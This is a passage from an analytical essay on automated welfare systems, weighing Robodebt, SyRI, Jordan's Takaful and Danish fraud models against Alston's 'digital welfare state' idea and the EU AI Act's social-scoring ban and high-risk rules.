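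On the other side, averaging does not require a computer, and the history of the scheme is mostly about people who had reason to know that the rule was unlawful. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not fit the legislation. In February 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March the proposal for cabinet said that no new law was necessary, did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that income assessment would not change. The Commission found that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had reversed. Tribunal members then rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the department kept using it. The Commission considered that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, yet it ran for almost three more years.

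Paul Henman, a University of Queensland scholar who had sent Alston evidence for the 2019 report, took this side in a 2025 article subtitled "Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure". According to Carney, Henman blames a public service culture too eager to please ministers. The Commission's recommendations also tend to support this view. Only two of the 57 are mainly about automated decisions, while 13 are about government lawyers and how they handle legal advice.

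The settlement gives nothing to some people who went through much of the same automated process, because their debts did not rest on averaging. They received the same notices about a mismatch with tax office data, but replied with their real income, and officials calculated their debts from those replies. Five of them objected, but Beach thought the exclusion was fair. In law, at least, the wrong lay in the averaging rule rather than in the automation. The new claim of misfeasance depended on what officials knew, and would have done so even if they had done everything on paper.

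The unlawful rule explains why the debts were false, but automation helps explain why there were so many. Without automation, officials applying the same rule would still have raised false debts, but probably thousands rather than hundreds of thousands. With a lawful rule, automated letters would have caused worry and paperwork but far fewer false debts. The evidence does not support the idea that putting a person back in the process would have been enough. Senior officials overrode or ignored lawyers and tribunal members, and a caseworker ordered to apply averaging would not have fared any better.

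Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, suggests a way to combine the two accounts. He describes a "clawback logic", in which the state's main concern is to recover money it thinks it has paid out wrongly. He argues that automation will go badly wrong once that concern defines its purpose. This is close to Alston's view that politics drives the technology. Moynihan's argument also means that the word "digital" describes the less important part of the problem.

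### Is a digital welfare state a new kind of state?

Academics quickly took up the term, often with changes. In 2020, Dencik and Kaun built on Alston's definition but described a new regime that produces "new forms of control and support", as quoted by van Gerven. Their version is less critical than Alston's because "support" could include helping people. Van Zoonen's version, a "transition to data-driven social policy", is more neutral still. Some lawyers now use the phrase as a convenient label. Carney cites articles with the phrase in their titles on judicial review in Britain and Australia and on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

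Van Gerven objects that the term has no explicit theory behind it. Writers call the digital welfare state new without saying how it differs from the old welfare state, so nobody can tell when a country has become one. To make this possible to judge, van Gerven borrows a 1993 scale from the political scientist Peter Hall, which sorts policy changes into three orders. In van Gerven's use, a first-order change adds new instruments, such as an online form for an existing benefit. A second-order change alters particular institutions or the way officials run them. A third-order change shifts the goals themselves, as would happen if a government stopped accepting any duty to protect people from poverty.

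Van Gerven classifies digitisation as a second-order change. Automated back offices and digital front desks are more than new tools, because they have changed how officials decide on and deliver benefits. But European states still accept the basic idea of welfare rights, and researchers have not yet found evidence that this has changed.

Alston makes the stronger claim, writing of "a complete reversal" of the idea that the state should answer to the individual. He says that people now have to prove themselves deserving instead of holding rights. In Hall's terms, that is a third-order change. Robodebt seems to fit this description, because it made people disprove debts that the state had only inferred. But the reversal was unlawful, and the government eventually had to admit it, so the older principle survived. This favours van Gerven's reading, though it may be little comfort to the people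 who paid in the meantime. A country whose parliament had openly legislated for Robodebt's burden of proof would be a stronger case for Alston.

The history of computers in welfare is another reason for caution about the word "new". The Nordic countries have long run their welfare systems from national registers, which let officials assess needs by the same standards across the country. Bovens and Zouridis were already writing about "screen-level bureaucracy" in 2002. In *The Automated Welfare State*, a book chapter, Carney says that early digitisation in Australia made the benefits agency more efficient and guarded against serious errors as the government cut its staff. Van Gerven also notes that automation may reduce the effect of officials' personal biases. But Danish systems now process complex tasks that call for discretion, which goes further than storing records. Registers that have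 worked well for decades are therefore weak evidence about software that raises debts automatically.

Defenders of the broad term can reply that its breadth is deliberate. Alston complained in 2019 that welfare specialists treated technology as separate from policy, and that "digital transformation" sounded too neutral for changes that were often political. A term that covers both technology and policy keeps them in view together, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to know which of the two to fix. In a 2025 article that Carney draws on, Maarten Bouwmeester tries to separate the risks of automation from those of welfare conditionality, meaning strict conditions on benefits. Bouwmeester lists political pressure for such conditions, secrecy about algorithms and a shortage of legal aid among the reasons that safeguards fail.

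But Carney does not think politics explains everything. He argues that Australia's reforms since the Royal Commission have restored ways for individuals to contest automated decisions but do little about harm to whole groups or its structural causes. He wants new regulatory bodies and closer oversight of systems before governments release them, partly because automation gives departments so much power over the people they deal with. Those proposals would make little sense if dishonest officials had been Robodebt's only problem.

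### Does the term fit poorer countries?

Alston's account assumes that a generous postwar welfare state gave way to something harsher. That fits Britain and perhaps Australia. Natile (2024), in *Reconciling Human Rights and Anti-Colonial Struggles*, describes a different history in countries that became independent between the 1950s and 1970s. They had to build social security with little money, and many had no mature welfare state to lose when the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank began in the 1980s to make loans conditional on spending cuts and privatisation.

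Natile agrees with much of the 2019 report but thinks its remedy is too limited, because human rights rules can prevent particular abuses, such as privacy violations, while leaving in place the trade, tax and technology rules that make poor countries depend on Western companies. In South Africa, for example, the World Bank's investment arm held a stake in the company behind the grant payments and praised the system as a model, while the company used recipients' data to sell them small loans. Natile also adds a mechanism missing from Alston's claim about austerity, suggesting that governments may pay for the technology out of the welfare budget. This is plausible, but Natile presents it as likely rather than measured, and the Andhra Pradesh trial found large gains for workers with no change in programme spending.

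Some of the sharpest doubts about focusing on technology came up at the NYU project's own events. In November 2023 the project interviewed Hiba Zayadin of Human Rights Watch about Takaful, a cash programme that Jordan launched in 2019 with World Bank support. *Poor Enough for the Algorithm?*, from the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, summarises the conversation. Takaful uses 57 indicators to rank applicants from least poor to poorest. It automatically excludes families that own a car less than five years old. High electricity use makes a family look better off, although poorer households often use more. A 2020 survey found that almost 75% of low- to middle-income households lived in badly insulated flats.

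Zayadin said that even a technically perfect algorithm would produce bad outcomes if the policy was flawed, and that the flaw was the attempt to rank people by poverty. Incomes rise and fall, so a ranking from a single assessment soon goes out of date. Robodebt rested on a similar mistake, since averaging also treats poor people's incomes as steadier than they are. The government, not an algorithm, excluded Syrian refugees and other non-Jordanians through the eligibility rules it set.

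Human Rights Watch instead wants universal support for everyone at vulnerable stages of life, and says this could cost less than 1% of Jordan's GDP. Universal support would remove ranking errors, but a government that won't find the extra money would have to pay each family less. For the poorest families, a badly targeted payment might then be worth more than a universal one. Zayadin makes a strong case that the targeting is flawed, but a less conclusive one for abandoning targeting whatever the budget.

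Colombia fits Alston's description even less well, because its government used data to expand welfare. During the pandemic it searched dozens of public and private databases to find 2.9 million people whom other programmes had missed, and paid many of them within weeks, without an application or any conditions. But Joan López, a researcher who spoke to the NYU project about it, said that recipients felt as if they had won a lottery. They didn't know why a secret algorithm had chosen them, and they saw the money as a gift instead of a right. Alston's concern about rights holders therefore still applies in Colombia, although his concern about cuts does not.

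The best argument for using one term in rich and poor countries alike is that the same systems spread between them. Chile's Childhood Alert System gives children risk scores for abuse and other harms. Victoria Adelmant, who later directed the NYU project, wrote in 2022 that its developers included the team whose earlier tool New Zealand's government had stopped on ethical grounds. The developers had written that acceptance of the system would be "simpler" in Chile because people there were used to the state processing their data to allocate benefits. A Chilean campaigner who knew only the local debate could easily have missed New Zealand's decision.

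## Welfare systems in the EU AI Act

In 2019 Alston asked governments to regulate welfare technology by law, and five years later the European Union did so, at least in part. Its *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, bans a few uses of artificial intelligence, imposes legal duties on others that it classes as high-risk, and leaves most software alone. The high-risk uses include deciding who gets benefits. The Act would probably have covered at least part of SyRI, but almost certainly not Robodebt, because a program that only applies a fixed rule is not "AI" under the Act.

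### How welfare entered the debate

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set out its plans for AI in a white paper in February 2020, the same month as the SyRI ruling. The white paper mentioned rejected benefit applications but focused mainly on privacy, consumer rights and discrimination. In *What rights matter?*, Niklas and Dencik (2021) used the 1,215 contributions to its public consultation to find out how much social rights counted in the debate. Both worked at Cardiff University, where Alston had met the Data Justice Lab's researchers in 2018.

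The researchers first counted keywords in the answers to the Commission's questionnaire. "Fundamental rights" appeared 249 times and "privacy" 226 times, while "social security" or "social protection" appeared once. They then read and coded submissions from 74 organisations, including companies, charities, trade unions and public authorities. Fifteen referred explicitly to social rights, and only six used the language of rights when they discussed public services.

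Niklas and Dencik acknowledge that the questionnaire had no question about social rights, so the count of one is a little unfair to the respondents. But they chose the 74 organisations partly for their relevance to social rights, so 15 out of 74 probably overstates the general level of interest. Either way, four months after Alston's report, his argument about neglected rights had barely reached the people answering the Commission.

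Some organisations did draw attention to welfare. A body representing French social security institutions wanted all of social security treated as high-risk. NJCM, the lead claimant in the Dutch case against SyRI, brought that case into the EU debate by raising the use of technology in "problem districts".

The Commission's draft law of April 2021 listed benefit systems as high-risk and banned some social scoring by public authorities. That November, Human Rights Watch's *How the EU's Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* (2021) argued that the draft did not meaningfully protect the right to social security. Most duties fell on the developer, so an agency that bought its software off the shelf would avoid them. Developers could certify most welfare systems themselves, and a person wrongly refused benefits would have no right to complain under the law.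 The scoring ban also seemed aimed at an all-purpose score of a citizen's trustworthiness, so it might miss narrower systems such as SyRI.

Later that month, 119 organisations joined the European Digital Rights (EDRi) network in a wider appeal, *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). The final Act met several of the campaigners' demands. It gives public agencies their own duties, including an impact assessment, lets people complain to a regulator, and extends the scoring ban to private companies. The campaigners did not get a ban on scoring benefit claimants for fraud. Human Rights Watch, EDRi and the French group La Quadrature du Net made a last attempt to get one two months before lawmakers reached a deal, which Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (2023) describes.

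Alston influenced the critics. Human Rights Watch cites his 2019 report for its opening warning, and also cites his April 2020 letter to the Irish government about identity cards. Niklas and Dencik quote his definition of the digital welfare state and rely on him to link it with spending cuts. Neither work discusses the NYU project. The two works are not quite independent, since Human Rights Watch thanks Niklas for his expert advice.

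Alston's influence on campaigners and scholars can be shown, but his influence on the lawmakers, who had a similar concern, cannot. The Act does not mention him or the "digital welfare state", though this is weak evidence because EU laws rarely credit individual experts. The order of events is better evidence. Benefit systems were on the high-risk list before Human Rights Watch published its analysis, and EDRi had asked for mandatory human rights impact assessments in 2020. Alston may still have helped to make these ideas respectable.

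### What the Act requires

Article 5(1)(c) bans AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to certain kinds of bad treatment. The ban covers treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk systems. Point 5(a), which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, covers AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check their data for bias and enable staff to oversee the results. Agencies must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. A developer can normally avoid its duties by showing that a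 system does only a minor task, such as translating an application. But this exception never applies to a system that profiles individuals, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *High-risk AI systems*.

Under Article 27, a public agency must assess the impact on fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk system. It must identify who is likely to be affected and how the system could harm them, and plan how it will respond to any harm. It must send the results to a regulator but does not need the regulator's approval. Since July 2026, an agency has been able to reuse parts of its data protection assessment. This saves work, but the agency could end up analysing little besides privacy, which is close to what Leijten feared after the SyRI ruling.

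Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an agency bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must significantly affect them in a way that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This would help a claimant whose benefit stops more than someone whom a system has flagged but whose case nobody has decided yet.

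Most of this is not yet in force. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. Euronews (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the start date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The stated reason was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

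For systems already in use on that date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the systems' design changes significantly. The omnibus therefore gave agencies another 16 months to introduce a system and still qualify for the 2030 deadline. The scoring ban has no such exception and has applied since 2 February 2025. Claimants probably cannot use Article 86 before December 2027, because it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system.

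### Would the Act have caught SyRI?

There is a good case for calling SyRI high-risk, though it only selected people for investigation and did not decide anyone's benefit. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes a system that flags benefit applications for a human case handler to check for fraud. The Commission classes it as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. SyRI searched whole districts rather than applications, but checking whether current claimants are entitled to their benefits also evaluates eligibility. The examples are only guidance, and the Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

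SyRI also looked for tax fraud, but Annex III does not list ordinary tax checks. A model that scored the same households only for unpaid tax might therefore fall outside the high-risk duties, which would give benefit claimants more protection than taxpayers, contrary to the usual pattern.

It is harder to say whether SyRI was the kind of social scoring the Act bans. It used data from many parts of people's lives to pick out suspects, and the Hague court found its effect on them significant and the intrusion disproportionate. Both findings fit the wording of the ban fairly well. However, the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) protect lawful evaluations made for a specific purpose, and the court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate one.

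The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices treat a welfare agency's fraud scores as banned if they rely on data with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality, but let agencies use lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit. By that standard, the legislation behind SyRI allowed a system that would now be banned, because almost any personal data could go into it. A version limited to income, address and household records would probably be lawful, though high-risk. Nobody outside the government knows which of these SyRI resembled.

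The Act would cover SyRI only if it was AI, which is uncertain because the State never disclosed the model. SyRI might fall outside the Act if officials chose every indicator and assigned every point by hand, but it would be covered if the model worked out its own weights from past cases. The Act lets a regulator demand a system's documentation, an advantage the claimants in The Hague did not have.

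### Would Robodebt count as AI?

Human Rights Watch read the 2021 draft of the AI Act as covering software that follows a well-defined sequence of rules, even though most technical definitions of AI would exclude it. The narrower final definition, in Article 3(1), requires an AI system to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and a recital excludes systems that automatically carry out rules written solely by people. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude basic data processing that follows explicit instructions without any learning, reasoning or modelling.

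One argument for bringing Robodebt under the Act is that its software inferred, in the ordinary sense of the word, what a person had earned each fortnight. Using hand-written rules does not automatically put a system outside the Act either. The 2026 omnibus lists "symbolic AI" and "expert and knowledge-based systems" among AI technologies, and such systems often rely on hand-written rules.

An expert system combines many rules to reach a conclusion about a case, while Robodebt's software only calculated an average. Officials had made the dubious inference themselves when they chose the averaging rule. The rule therefore almost certainly isn't AI under the Act, even though Annex III expressly mentions AI used to "reclaim" benefits, which was Robodebt's purpose.

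In January 2021 the French family benefits agency, CAF, updated its software for a new housing benefit formula. CAF later admitted delays and errors for 60,000 to 120,000 people, or 1 to 2% of recipients. One woman found that she supposedly owed €1,400, and a caseworker could see that the software was wrong but could not correct it. Human Rights Watch cited the system as an example of high-risk AI under the draft AI Act, but a program that only applies a benefit formula would probably not meet the final Act's definition of AI. An agency that uses a crude fixed rule can therefore have fewer duties under the Act than one that uses a more accurate statistical model.

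### The dispute over Danish fraud algorithms

The clearest argument so far over the scoring ban concerns Denmark. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examined Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays most Danish benefits, and ATP, the pension organisation that administers them for it. According to Amnesty International UK's *Denmark new report mass surveillance and discrimination automated welfare state*, the two bodies use up to 60 models to flag people for fraud investigations, and Amnesty got partial access to four.

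One of the models, "Really Single", predicts whether people who claim benefits as single parents or single pensioners actually live with a partner. It looks for unusual living arrangements, which could count against people with disabilities who live apart from a spouse, or migrants who live in multigenerational households. Another, "Model Abroad", looks for people who may have left the country while still claiming. It takes into account the strength of a person's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area, which Amnesty argues is discrimination by national origin. Amnesty also interviewed people who had been investigated or feared they would be, and one compared the experience to "sitting at the end of a gun".

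Amnesty's social scoring argument follows the wording of Article 5. The authority merges data about residence, family, citizenship and travel from many public registers, uses them to classify people, and investigates some of them intrusively as a result. Amnesty concluded that the system appears to be banned and should stop, and asked the Commission to clarify which practices count as social scoring. The Commission published the guidelines with the welfare fraud example less than three months later, but the Act already required it to write guidelines.

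*Denmark's AI-Driven Welfare System raises concerns over privacy and discrimination* (Hoosen, 2024) reports that the authority denies doing social scoring and says its practices have a legal basis, but that it had not given a detailed rebuttal. The authority did answer Amnesty before publication, and an editor's note in GIJN's *How We Did It*, an account of the two-year investigation, records that the Danish authorities disputed specific findings.

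Instead of simply denying the claim, the authority could argue that some Danish benefits depend on living alone or living in Denmark, so data about a person's household or time abroad are relevant to whether they qualify. That makes it difficult to say that the authority is using data from an unrelated context. Using citizenship data is harder to defend, because Danish citizens can move abroad too. Amnesty's other argument, that the treatment is disproportionate, would need figures on how often each model flags people from different groups and how many of those people turn out to be innocent. Because Amnesty did not get full access to the code and data, its evidence is strong on which characteristics the models use but weaker on how much discrimination results.

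On balance, the Danish models look more like high-risk systems than banned ones, though "Model Abroad" is the most doubtful case. Any model that counts as social scoring has been illegal since February 2025, while the authority can keep using one that is only high-risk largely as it is until August 2030.

### Can a product law protect benefits?

The Act regulates AI systems somewhat like machinery or toys, with checks before sale and most of the responsibility on the manufacturer. Human Rights Watch objects that this approach overlooks why a government buys the system. It quotes a study of an Austrian algorithm that sorted jobseekers. According to the study, the algorithm began as a way to serve more people on a stagnating budget, but the ministry later saw it as "a means for budget cuts". Even if a developer removed every statistical bias from such a model, the ministry could still use it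 to give people less help. The Austrian case is better evidence for Alston's austerity claim than anything in his own two paragraphs about it.

Digital-only access is another gap in the Act. An Irish woman in her 70s lost her pension for 18 months, about €13,000, because she refused to register for an identity card that she did not think was compulsory. The Irish government used facial recognition to check the photographs for these cards, and the Act may regulate that. But she lost her pension because a rule made the card a condition of payment, and testing the facial recognition would not have changed that rule. Such testing would also not help people who cannot use an online form.

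Defenders of the Act reasonably answer that no single law should try to do all this. The EU passed the Act under its power to regulate the internal market, while member states still set their own benefit levels. If every spreadsheet counted as AI, regulators would have far more systems to supervise and less time for the dangerous ones. Other laws also cover much of what the Act leaves out. Human rights law stopped SyRI, and ordinary administrative law was enough to defeat Robodebt.

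Relying on other law delays action against harmful systems. Robodebt ran for more than four years and ended partly because someone was willing to sue, whereas the Act is supposed to make agencies look for harm before they switch a system on. Lawmakers could extend that duty to simple software that reclaims money without calling it AI. The claim that a narrow law is easier to enforce is also still a prediction, because regulators cannot enforce the high-risk duties before December 2027.

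One advantage of the narrow definition, which its critics tend to overlook, is that member states have more freedom to regulate the software it excludes. Human Rights Watch complained that states generally cannot add their own rules for AI systems unless the Act allows it, but this restriction does not apply to software outside the definition. A government would therefore have more freedom to require a lawyer to approve every automated debt scheme, however simple the program, than if the Act had covered Robodebt.
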